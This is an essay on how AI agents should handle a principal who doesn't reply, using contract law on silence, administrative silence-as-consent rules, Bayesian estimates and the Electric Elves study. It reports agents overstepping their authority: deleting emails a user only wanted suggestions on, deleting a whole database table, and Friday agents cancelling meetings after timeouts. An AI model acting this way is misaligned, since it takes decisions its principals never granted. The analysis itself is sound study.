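# How AI agents should act when their principal is silent, absent or unreachable

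## When an agent needs an answer and gets none

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The seller of a house is the estate agent's principal, and the owner of a mailbox is the principal of a program that sorts the mail. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI agents as delegation in this ordinary sense. The user authorizes the agent to act within some scope and expects it to stay there. Older software had permissions set in advance for each file and role. An AI agent gets most of its authority from instructions in ordinary language, which leave things out. For example, someone who types "clear out my inbox" has probably not considered whether the agent should delete a receipt from 2019.

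When an agent reaches a point that its instructions don't cover, asking its principal usually resolves the problem. Sometimes, though, the agent gets no reply or has nobody to ask, and a deadline is approaching. Ship's captains, stewards of distant estates and doctors with unconscious patients faced this problem long before AI agents did. AI agents face it all the time because people give them long tasks in order to go and do something else.

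### Silent, absent, unreachable

"No answer" covers three situations that call for different behaviour.

A principal is silent when the agent's question has reached them but they haven't replied. For example, an agent booking a plumber texts its principal "Tuesday or Thursday?" and the message shows as delivered, but the principal doesn't answer.

A principal is absent when they are not watching and the agent could reach them only after a delay or by inconveniencing them. For example, someone asks an agent to book a birthday dinner and then goes to the cinema. A phone call would reach them but spoil the film, and if the agent waits until the film ends, the restaurant may have given the table away.

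A principal is unreachable when the agent has no way to contact them before the deadline. For example, a traveller is on a nine-hour flight without internet, and the hotel will cancel the room in three hours unless somebody confirms it.

When a principal is silent, the agent has already asked and has to decide how to interpret the lack of a reply. When the principal is absent, the agent can still choose whether to interrupt them with a question. When the principal is unreachable, the agent can't ask, so it has to find someone else who is allowed to decide or settle the matter alone.

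Whether an agent can reach its principal depends on which channels the agent has and how soon it needs the answer, more than on where the principal is. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces in which a user hands over a task and leaves. The people who must approve the work are away until the task ends, and the agent has no tool for sending a request to any employee. It can only read the office chat and post results there, so it couldn't reach the approvers even if they were at desks down the corridor. The agent can either do part of the job, then stop and report, or finish by breaking a rule.

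The boundary between the situations is also partly a matter of probability. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a busy person who checks on several agents now and then. In each time period the person is available with probability *a*, independently of earlier periods. A question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question. Meanwhile the agent can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model includes a penalty for each period of delay but no hard deadline. If we add a deadline *T* periods away, and no other question competes for the person's attention, the chance that the question is still open at the deadline is (1 − *a*)^*T*. With half-hour periods and a deadline in three hours, *T* is 6. If *a* is 0.2, that chance is about 26%. If *a* is 0.05, it is about 74%, and an agent would do well to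 plan as if the person were unreachable. The model requires *a* to be above zero, so the person always becomes available eventually.

In the extreme case, the principal never answers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, considers agents that keep running after their principals die, lose the keys that control the agents, or, as members of an online collective, stop taking part. It notes that every governance instrument now proposed for AI agents assumes a principal who "persists, watches, and can be found". That assumption fails only temporarily when the principal is on a nine-hour flight. When the principal has died, it fails permanently, and the agent can no longer plan to hold everything until the principal returns.

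### A missing permission and missing evidence

What an agent lacks when no answer comes depends on how its designers built it.

A permission-based agent takes certain actions only after explicit authorization. It may read files freely, for example, but must stop and ask before deleting one or spending money. In an AI agent, this pause is usually enforced by the harness, the software around the language model that runs its tools and passes its requests to the user. One design rule in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) is that a running harness never answers an approval request automatically. If the user stops the agent while a request is open, the harness withdraws the request, rejects any later answer to it, and informs the model that nobody refused. The last step guards against a bug in which a program that is shutting down answers its own open requests with "cancel", and the agent, when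 it restarts, mistakes this for a refusal by the user.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies that run many agents, has the same three-way split at a higher level. A sensitive action, such as permanently blocking a bank account, goes to a human for approval. If the human approves, the agent continues. If the human rejects the request, the action ends. If the human doesn't answer before the timeout, the action either ends, just as it would after a rejection, or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured the system.

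When the principal doesn't answer, the permission-based agent still lacks permission, even if it can predict very well what the principal would say.

An inference agent acts on its own estimate of what the principal wants. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes one for the narrow task of deciding which of a user's data other software may see. The researchers asked people what they would allow in a series of short scenarios, then gave such decisions to a language model as examples so that it could predict the answer to a new request. This method requires no retraining and, in principle, no further questions to the user.

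When an inference agent asks something and gets no reply, it can continue with the estimate it had before asking. It lacks only the new evidence that would have confirmed or corrected that estimate. This is harder to notice than a missing permission, which visibly blocks an action, because a guess based on last month's information looks from outside exactly like one based on this morning's.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, draw nearly the same line from the side of the task. They speak of a specification gap when the agent doesn't have the details that an operation requires. Told to "give Sarah a bonus", an agent with access to the payroll still needs to know which Sarah, how much and why, and if it fills in the blanks itself it has made a decision on the user's behalf without saying so. They speak of an authority gap when the next step would create a commitment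 or a high-impact change and the user has not clearly approved that exact step. (They add a third, for cases where the agent cannot confirm the state of things, such as whether its last command went through. Often the agent can check that without the principal.)

People easily confuse the first two gaps because one reply often closes both. "Yes, Sarah Lindqvist, $500, for the March launch" supplies both the details and the approval. Without that reply the agent has neither, and finding the details elsewhere does not give it approval. If it finds an old email in which the manager promised Sarah Lindqvist $500, it knows whom to pay and how much, but it still doesn't know whether it may pay.

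Most agents mix the permission-based and inference designs, asking before some actions and guessing on the rest. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists five things an agent may do when information is missing: ask and wait, go ahead and ask at the same time, go ahead and state its assumption, go ahead as if the assumption were a fact, or leave out the affected part without saying so. A permission-based agent asks and waits, while an inference agent goes ahead on an assumption, stated or not. The classification covers only the agent's first response, however, and an agent that asks and waits also needs a rule for what to do once it can no longer expect an answer.

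### Two rules for the case of no answer

The two designs come with two rules, each natural enough.

Under the default-deny rule, an agent takes only actions that someone has authorized, so if it asks for permission and gets no answer, it doesn't act. Under the best-guess rule, an agent that gets no answer does what it thinks the principal would most likely want.

Under default-deny, an agent does nothing without permission, so it can allow harm by waiting. People who adopt the rule as the safe option tend to overlook this. In mild cases, work stops. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that work for the same person and have both paused. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If that person has gone home, the agents lose a night's work over two small questions. In worse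 cases, the agent doesn't step in to stop a loss because nobody has told it to. For example, a traveller might land to find the hotel room gone, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

When the best-guess rule fails, the agent does something the principal didn't want. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention a known type of failure in which an agent, asked to "get rid of" a particular record, deletes the entire database table. The rule would not have stopped the agent from acting on its reading of the request, because it ranks the principal's possible wishes by likelihood and doesn't account for how much damage the agent would do by picking the wrong one.

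A principal can have reason to object even when an agent guesses their wishes correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe Emily, who asks an agent to go through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks immediately and finds that the deleted messages were promotions and the archived ones didn't matter. The agent predicted her wishes correctly, but she had asked only for suggestions, and the decision about her mailbox was hers. Zhang and colleagues say that being able to delete files in a workspace is not the same as having permission to.

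The two demands can appear in one document. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which seems to support the inference agent. Yet the Spec also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI wrote that warning about a user who is present and might think better of an angry email, but it applies at least as strongly when the user is asleep, because a sleeping user can't object.

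### The overnight server

For example, an agent might be moving an online shop to a new server overnight. At 2 a.m. it sees that the disk will be full at 5 a.m., which will take the shop down. The owner wakes at 7. The owner's instructions covered the move but didn't mention a full disk.

| What the agent does at 2 a.m. | What it costs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 | The disk fills at 5 a.m. and the shop is down until the owner wakes at 7 |
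| Buys extra storage | $40 | The shop stays up |
| Deletes old backups | Nothing, or $20,000 if the owner needed them | The shop stays up; the agent cannot restore the backups |
| Pauses image uploads | $30 | The disk fills at 7 a.m. instead of 5 |

Pausing the uploads is a holding action, the term used in the later calculations for a reversible step that does little harm, delays the deadline or limits the loss, and leaves the real decision to the principal. The pause doesn't fix the disk problem. It only delays the overflow from 5 a.m. to 7 a.m., when the owner should be awake. It also leaves no margin, so if the owner sleeps ten minutes late, the outage still happens.

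At 2 a.m. the owner is absent. If the agent can wake the owner by phone, the owner loses some sleep but avoids the $600 problem. If the agent can only send an email, which the owner will read over breakfast, the owner is unreachable until after the deadline. If the agent sends a message, sees that it was delivered and has no reply by 3 a.m., the owner is silent. The costs in the table are the same in each case.

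Suppose the agent follows default-deny strictly. It requests approval at 2 a.m., waits, and lets the shop go down at 5. It doesn't pause the uploads, because nobody authorized that either. When the owner wakes up, the request is still unanswered and the shop has lost $600, which $40 would have prevented.

An agent following the best-guess rule might reason that people rarely go back to old backups and that owners like to save money, and so delete the backups. The owner will probably never notice. But if one of the backups held the only copy of last year's orders, the agent has cost the owner $20,000 to save $40. Another agent following the same rule might guess that any owner would happily pay $40 to keep a shop open, and buy the storage. Under this rule, the choice depends on the agent's estimate of what the owner wants. The most useful number for that estimate would be the probability that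 the owner needs the backups, but the table omits it because the agent doesn't know it at 2 a.m.

Before the agent changes anything, it has to interpret the owner's silence, decide how long to wait and what to do in the meantime, and look for someone else with the authority to decide. If it finds nobody, it has to estimate what the owner would want and judge how reliable that estimate is. Then it refuses, waits or acts, and at 7 a.m. it has to tell the owner what it did.

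## What silence tells the agent

Suppose the agent moving the online shop writes to the owner at 2 a.m., "I'll buy $40 of extra storage at 4 unless you object", and gets no reply. The silence doesn't establish that the owner has agreed, even though the owner had a chance to object. Buyers and sellers have long tried to treat each other's silence as agreement, and courts usually reject this.

### The uncle's letter

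The standard English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1862. Paul Felthouse, a London builder, wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. After they talked in December 1860, the uncle thought he had bought it for £30, and the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). The nephew wrote on 1 January to point out the mistake. The next day the uncle offered to split the difference at £30 15s and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine".

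The nephew never replied, but he meant to sell the horse. When he auctioned his farming stock on 25 February, he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that the horse was already taken. Bindley forgot and sold it to someone else for £33. The uncle sued Bindley for selling his property, a claim that could succeed only if he had owned the horse on the day of the auction. The uncle won at trial, but the full court ruled against him.

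Justice Willes held that the uncle had "no right to impose" a sale that his nephew could avoid only by writing to refuse. The offer would stay open until the nephew accepted it by writing back or the uncle withdrew it. Willes accepted that the nephew meant to sell at £30 15s, but the nephew hadn't told his uncle so or done anything else to bind himself. The uncle therefore didn't own the horse, even though he had written a clear letter, waited more than seven weeks and guessed his nephew's wishes correctly.

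Lawyers have since questioned the result, because telling an auctioneer to keep a horse out of a sale looks a lot like accepting an offer by conduct. Justice Keating, who agreed with Willes, added that there would probably have been "some difficulty" if the uncle had sued the nephew instead. In the later case *Rust v Abbey Life Assurance*, the Court of Appeal did infer acceptance from a customer's failure to reject an insurance policy for seven months. Willes's reason is still more convincing than his result, because if an offer could bind everyone who ignored it, anyone could make work for other people by sending them letters.

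The agent's 2 a.m. message has the same form as the uncle's letter. Contract law applies to it only by analogy, since the agent isn't selling the owner anything and the owner did choose to employ the agent. But the reason for the rule applies well to agents. People give tasks to agents so that they don't have to attend to those tasks themselves. If an agent could turn any proposal into an instruction by announcing it, its principal would have to read every message in time to object.

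The case doesn't support treating silence as a refusal either. The uncle's offer was still open on the morning of the auction, and an agent's unanswered request likewise stays open, so the owner can still say yes at 3:30.

### Silence between people who have dealt before

The United Nations sales convention (CISG), a treaty that governs many international sales of goods, has the same rule in article 18(1): "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." The words "in itself" leave room for silence to count as acceptance when combined with other facts, such as the parties' earlier dealings. UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's commission on trade law, collected court decisions on the article. A Danish court found no acceptance where the parties had never dealt with each other. A federal court in New York found that two parties' earlier dealings obliged one of them to object promptly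 to an offer, and that by delaying it had accepted. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, rejects the idea that the person making an offer can create such an obligation alone by including a clause that makes the other side's silence binding.

American law has a list of exceptions. It appears in section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the case law that isn't a statute but that courts often follow. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reprints the text. Silence counts as acceptance in three situations only:

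- Someone takes the benefit of services they could reasonably have rejected, and has reason to know that the provider expects payment.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the other person stays silent intending to accept.
- Because of previous dealings or for some other reason, it is reasonable to expect the other person to speak up if they don't want the deal.

(A separate rule binds people who treat offered goods as their own, for example by using them.)

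Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) illustrates the services exception with a carpenter who passes a house with a collapsing porch. If the owner stands by while the carpenter repairs it, knowing the carpenter expects to be paid, the owner must pay. But an owner who is away has no opportunity to reject the work, so the exception is little help to an agent whose principal is absent or unreachable.

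Paul Felthouse might well have got his horse under the exception for intended silence, because he had said that silence would count as acceptance and his nephew meant to accept. But the exception depends on what the principal is thinking, so it is of little use to an agent at the moment of decision. Williston points out in *The Law of Contracts* that people stay silent for many reasons, and that their silence is ambiguous even when the person making the offer said how it would be read.

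The last exception, previous dealings, is the one most likely to matter between an agent and its principal. In the classic case, *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co* (1893), Hobbs sent eelskins to a whip manufacturer, which kept them for some months without a word and then wouldn't pay. The company had accepted and paid for skins he sent in the same way four or five times before. Justice Holmes held that a jury could treat its long silence as acceptance. He agreed that a stranger can't make someone a buyer by posting goods to them, but because of the earlier dealings the company had in effect a standing offer for skins of the right kind, so it had "a duty to act about them" when a batch arrived. Holmes looked at the company's conduct rather than its private thoughts, much as Willes had disregarded the nephew's private intention because no conduct towards the uncle went with it.

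Some agents will have a history like that. If the agent has written "I'll renew the security certificate tonight unless you object" five times, and each time the owner has let it happen and paid the bill, the sixth message resembles the sixth batch of eelskins. But the history covers only similar actions. Holmes's reasoning applied to skins over twenty-two inches long and fit for the company's business, and five certificate renewals are no precedent for buying storage, let alone deleting backups. The owner must also have known about the earlier renewals, or they are no evidence of what the owner accepts.

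### Where silence counts as consent

Some institutions deliberately treat silence as approval on a large scale. In France, an application to a public authority is, in principle, approved if the authority doesn't reply within two months. Service Public's *Rule of silence equals agreement (SVA)*, the French government's guide for citizens, gives the example of a complete application that the right authority receives on 1 June 2026, which is approved on 1 August if nobody answers. France introduced the rule in 2013. According to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, a 2006 EU directive inspired the reform by encouraging member states to adopt tacit authorisation after a fixed period.

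The rule has many exceptions. Silence means refusal for complaints and appeals, for most claims for money, for disputes between an authority and its own staff, and where automatic acceptance would endanger national security or public order. The government can add further exceptions by decree. In 2018 the deputy de La Raudière complained in *Amendement No 440* that the exceptions had emptied the rule of substance, since it applied to only 1,200 of the roughly 3,600 procedures it might have covered.

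Spain has a similar law, *Ley 39/2015, de 1 de octubre, del Procedimiento Administrativo Común* (2015), published in its official gazette, the BOE. If the authority doesn't reply, an application is granted unless another law provides otherwise. Silence counts as a refusal, however, if approval would transfer powers over public property or public services, or permit activities that could damage the environment. It also counts as a refusal of claims for damages against the state. An applicant can appeal against a silent refusal, and if the authority ignores the appeal too, the applicant usually wins, though not in cases involving public property, the environment or damages. Both countries let silence approve routine requests, but not those where a mistaken approval could be expensive or hard to undo.

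Diplomats use a silence procedure to adopt texts without a meeting. Someone circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes unless a member objects in time. In March 2020, when the pandemic made meetings impracticable, the UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) authorised the Assembly's President to use this procedure with a deadline of at least 72 hours. Under the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the President sent every member state a letter with the draft and the exact deadline for objections. If nobody objected, a second letter confirmed the adoption. If a member objected, the second letter announced that the silence had been broken, and the draft could go back for consultation, revision and another round. In June 2020 a draft on how to hold votes during the pandemic,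 the UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020), failed because a member broke the silence.

The procedure also handles routine business. In *Simplified written procedure* (2026), the Council of the EU asked member states to approve draft replies to parliamentary questions. Their ambassadors had already examined the drafts on 22 July 2026. If no government emailed an objection by 16:00 on 27 July, the replies would count as adopted.

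These arrangements are tolerable for roughly the same reasons. The rule is set before the question comes up, and not by the person who benefits from the silence. Somebody can establish that notice arrived. In France, the two-month period for an approval begins only when the authority entitled to decide has the application, so an application held by the wrong office can't be approved by default. The authority must also send a receipt stating what its silence will mean, as a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, explains. The period is fixed, and everyone knows when it ends. Objecting is easy, since one email is enough to stop a text in the Council. France also gives an authority four months to withdraw an unlawful approval that resulted from its silence.

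The shop owner could set up a similar rule in one sentence: "If I've opened your message and haven't objected within an hour, you may spend up to $50 to keep the shop running." An hour's silence after the owner opens the message would then authorise the storage purchase. Without that instruction, the 2 a.m. message has a deadline and an easy way to object, but no agreed rule and no sign that the owner has seen it. A coding agent whose timeout turns an unanswered question into a go-ahead has the same problem, because the timeout supplies the fixed period but none of the other conditions.

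An agent also shouldn't try to acquire such a rule by writing "From now on I'll take no reply as a yes" and treating silence as agreement. The UN General Assembly did almost exactly this. A letter from the President of the UN General Assembly (2020) records that the proposal to allow decisions by silence was itself under a silence procedure until noon on 27 March, and took effect at 12:01. This is uncomfortably close to the uncle's letter, but it was easier to accept because the members had protections that a sleeping shop owner lacks: they were governments with permanent staff in New York, any of them could have stopped the proposal, and the rule expired at the end of May unless they extended it.

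### Silence as evidence

Whether or not silence gives the agent authority, it can be evidence, sometimes strong evidence, of what the principal wants.

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the owner would approve of its proposal at 0.70. From experience, it expects an owner who reads such a message and approves to stay silent half the time, because the message invites no answer. An owner who reads it and objects stays silent only a tenth of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after silence: take the share of cases in which the owner approves and is silent, and divide it by the share of all cases in which the owner is silent. If the owner certainly read the message, that is

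(0.70 × 0.5) / (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.38 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose that, when the agent sends the message, the owner has an 80% chance of not reading it before the deadline. An owner who doesn't read it will be silent whether they would have approved or objected. An approving owner is then silent with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and an objecting owner with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Because these probabilities are close, silence raises the probability of approval only from 0.70 to 0.72.

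The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 messages, 700 of them to owners who would approve, along with two variations.

| Situation | Silent and would approve | Silent and would object | Chance of approval after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner certainly reads the message | 350 | 30 | 0.92 |
| 20% chance that the owner doesn't read it | 420 | 84 | 0.83 |
| 80% chance that the owner doesn't read it | 630 | 246 | 0.72 |
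| Owner certainly reads it, but puts off saying no | 140 | 180 | 0.44 |

Even a 20% chance that the owner hasn't read the message makes their silence much less informative. A "delivered" mark on a phone at 2 a.m. is weak evidence that the owner read the message, since it mostly shows that the phone was on. An agent trying to interpret silence therefore learns more by checking whether the owner has opened the message than by refining its other estimates.

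The last row describes an owner who answers "sure" straight away to things they like and leaves awkward messages for later, as plenty of people do with email. This owner stays silent 20% of the time when they approve and 60% of the time when they object, so silence should make the agent less confident of approval than it was before it asked. An agent can learn which kind of owner it has only by finding out what that person's earlier silences meant.

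Whether silence gives an agent authority is a separate question from how strongly it suggests approval. A government that dislikes a draft may let the deadline pass because it doesn't want to look obstructive. Its silence is poor evidence of approval, but the text is still adopted because the members had a rule that silence counts as acceptance. Paul Felthouse had no such rule to rely on. His nephew's dealings with the auctioneer were better evidence of consent than most agents will ever have, but they gave him no right to the horse.

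This is why a 0.92 probability of approval isn't permission. If it were, an agent that started out at 0.92 could have bought the storage without asking, and requiring it to ask would have been pointless. Owners require agents to ask so that the decision stays with the owner, including the freedom to decide against what everyone expects. Of the 380 silent owners in the first row, 30 would have objected, and under the contract rule they lose nothing by not replying.

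An inference agent that is already allowed to buy storage on its own judgment can take the 0.92 probability into account when deciding. A permission-based agent's request is still unanswered at 4 a.m., however likely the owner is to approve it at breakfast.

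## How long to wait and what to do meanwhile

An agent whose question goes unanswered has to decide whether to keep waiting. Most designers set a timeout in advance, which in current software ranges from 60 seconds to seven days. In 2000, a research group in California tried a five-minute timeout on its own members. The results were bad enough that the group developed a method for choosing how long to wait.

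### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, software agents that worked for researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Ten people in one research group used them heavily between June and December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which ordered lunch, tracked the user's location, put them forward to give talks and rescheduled meetings when they were running late. Friday could reach the user through a box on their computer screen, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

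Friday's hardest task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew this better than Friday, but every question interrupted the user, and if the answer came slowly, colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two sets of rules, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask. When the rules led Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Sometimes none came, and colleagues who had turned up for the meeting were left waiting.

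The researchers then gave Friday a five-minute limit, after which it acted on its own. This helped at first, but once the agents were running around the clock, David Pynadath's Friday got no answer within five minutes and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Milind Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had learned too broad a rule from a few examples and applied it when the time ran out. The same kind of mistake led it to cancel Tambe's meeting with the division director. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

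Friday's rules left the decision to the user, so it asked. When the user hadn't replied after five minutes, Friday made the decision itself, with no more information than it had when it asked.

### Choosing once between acting and asking

Earlier systems mostly made a single choice between acting and asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes a clear example. LookOut was a program that read incoming email and offered to put appointments in the user's calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something from the text of a message. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if they didn't. LookOut weighted these values by the probability and took the option with the highest expected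 value. Typically this meant doing nothing when the probability was low, asking when it was middling, and acting when it was high.

LookOut also had a timeout. If the user ignored its question, the program's animated assistant waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the user probably wanted the service, or if it detected them saying "hmmm". Scerri and colleagues write that LookOut doesn't deal with the possibility of getting no timely answer. That's a little unfair to Horvitz, but LookOut's problem was easier than Friday's. A user who ignored LookOut's offer could still call it up later with one click, so withdrawing did almost no harm, whereas a roomful of people kept waiting when Friday did nothing.

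### Strategies that plan for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a plan made before the agent asks that sets who has the decision, for how long, and what happens if they don't make it in time. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human user, A gives it to the agent, and a number in brackets is a time limit in minutes. H(5)A therefore means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". The agent that cancelled Pynadath's meeting used this timeout. H by itself means asking and waiting indefinitely.

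The letter D stands for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. H(5)DH(10)A means the agent asks, waits five minutes, postpones the meeting, waits another ten minutes, and then decides. A strategy can also include passing the question to someone else who can decide.

To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of four things:

- how good the user's decision would be, and how good its own would be
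- how likely the user is to reply by any given time
- how much it costs to leave the decision open
- how much time a D would gain, and what it would cost.

For the strategy HA, asking and then acting, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

t is the time since the agent asked, and T is the time at which it stops waiting. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, so the area under P between two times is the chance that the reply comes between them. Q_H(t) is the expected quality of the user's decision at time t, which accounts for how often the user would be wrong and how bad the errors would be. Q_A(T) is the expected quality of the agent's decision at time T, measured in the same way. W(t) is the total loss from leaving the decision open until t. N(T) is the chance that no reply has come by T, which is the area under P from T onwards.

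The integral sums over the cases in which the user answers in time, and the other term covers those in which the agent has to decide after incurring the full cost of waiting. If the strategy includes a D, the agent subtracts the D's cost and calculates later waiting costs as if it were earlier. For example, when Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes at its starting time, the waiting costs are again those of a meeting that starts in 15 minutes.

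In their worked version of the model, Scerri and colleagues assume a constant reply rate r, so a user who hasn't replied yet is equally likely to reply in the next minute however long the agent has already waited. The chance of no reply by time T is N(T) = e^(−rT), and the average wait for a reply is 1/r.

This largely explains why five minutes was such a poor limit. On average, users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on the Palm, and about two days when deciding whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at a constant rate in each case, the chance of one within five minutes is 63% at the desk, 8% on the Palm and 0.2% for the talk. When Friday asked about a talk and waited only five minutes, it would almost always end up deciding alone, so there was little point in asking.

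The quality of Friday's own decisions also mattered. The model gives H(5)A a high score when the user and agent would decide about equally well, and a very low score when the user's decision would be ten times better.

Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the user's decision would be better than its own. Getting more time is most worthwhile when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time is wasted if the user will hardly ever reply and unnecessary if they are about to. The right number of delays depends on the situation.

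### What months of use showed

The group rebuilt Friday with a Markov decision process, a method that looks ahead through the possible sequences of events and finds the best action for each situation the agent might face. Friday's plan for a single meeting covered 2,800 such situations, so it could change its strategy when, for example, the user left the office. It could no longer postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could also set hard limits, and some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime.

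Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes itself. None of the earlier disasters happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. This is decent evidence that the new version was much better, though it comes from a small group that included the system's designers. The evidence also doesn't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of telling Friday that a wrong cancellation does serious harm, which the old rules had left out.

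By the model's estimates, waiting indefinitely for an answer can be far worse than deciding alone. For a small meeting, with the user in their office, deciding alone at once scored 14.8, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting where the user would only be listening and was away from the building, asking first was no better than deciding alone, and waiting indefinitely scored about −2 × 10^17. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but no plausible penalty would have made endless waiting a good choice while people stood around in a meeting room.

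In tests that varied how much harm postponing a meeting would do, Friday asked most often when the harm was moderate. It could postpone without asking when the harm was small, because a mistake hardly mattered, and could confidently decide not to postpone when the harm was very large.

A simple timeout was good enough for one job. The group chose its weekly speaker by auction, and the agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Conditions were nearly the same each week, so the researchers could replace the whole planning system with three lines of code that followed the strategy HA. On the logs of three past auctions, this code closed the bidding at about the same times as the planning system. In simulations with 3 to 25 randomly generated decision-makers, however, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

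The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't mark them late and postpone the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about privacy and office norms as well as autonomy.

### Waiting on the overnight server

The same reasoning applies to the agent that asks the shop's owner at 2 a.m. about a disk that will be full at 5. Suppose the owner replies at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance of a reply within three hours is

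1 − e^(−0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.26

so there is a 74% chance of no reply by 5 a.m. An outage would cost $600, and pausing the image uploads to keep the shop up until 7 would cost $30. The owner will have to pay for a permanent fix under every plan, so the comparison leaves that out.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and keep waiting | 0.74 × $600 | $444 |
| Ask and pause uploads at once | $30 | $30 |
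| Ask, wait, and pause uploads just before 5 a.m. | 0.74 × $30 | $22 |

In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, the plan in the bottom row is H(180)DH, which means the agent asks, waits three hours, then postpones the deadline and leaves the decision with the owner. Whether it should buy the storage without permission is a separate question that depends on how likely the owner is to approve.

Nearly all of the saving comes from being willing to pause the uploads. Waiting until 4:55 to pause them saves another $8 on average, because the owner might reply first and make the pause unnecessary. But the $22 is right only if a pause at 4:55 gains as much time as one at 2:00, and on a nearly full disk it might not. If there's more than about a 2% chance that a late pause will fail to keep the shop up, the agent should pause the uploads at 2 a.m. and accept the $30.

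### When the reply rate is wrong

The agent will usually know the consequences of waiting or acting better than the principal's reply rate. Misjudging that rate matters a lot if the agent plans only to wait, and much less if it plans to take a holding action when no reply comes.

| Replies per hour | Chance of a reply by 5 a.m. | Loss from waiting only | Loss from waiting, then pausing uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
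| 0.02 | 6% | $565 | $28 |
| 0.1 | 26% | $444 | $22 |
| 0.5 | 78% | $134 | $7 |
| 1 | 95% | $30 | $1 |

Suppose the agent has learned from daytime messages that the owner replies at a rate of 1 per hour, but the rate at night is 0.1. The agent expects waiting alone to cost about $30, which looks no worse than pausing the uploads at once, but it actually costs $444. If the agent plans to pause the uploads before 5, the same mistake costs about $21 more than it expected.

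An agent can easily overestimate the rate at which its owner replies. If it averages the owner's past reply times, it leaves out the messages the owner never answered. It may also have measured the rate when it was asking only two questions a day. Scerri and colleagues point out that giving a user many decisions at once makes a prompt reply to any one of them less likely, so an owner who gets ten agents will answer each more slowly.

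Assuming a constant reply rate can also be wrong, because people are usually either around or not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner is up late and would reply in ten minutes on average, and an 80% chance that they are asleep until 7. The chance of a reply by 5 a.m. is then 20%, not far from the 26% above. But after half an hour of silence, the chance that the owner is awake has fallen to about 1%, and the agent has little reason to keep waiting before it deals with the disk. An agent that assumed a constant rate would think a reply within the next ten minutes was as likely at 2:30 as at 2:00.

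Assuming a constant reply rate can bring back the original meeting-room problem. Scerri and colleagues show that if the rate is constant and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because its prospects never get worse. This is correct if the rate really is constant, but a serious mistake if the user can't reply, for example because they left their phone in a taxi.

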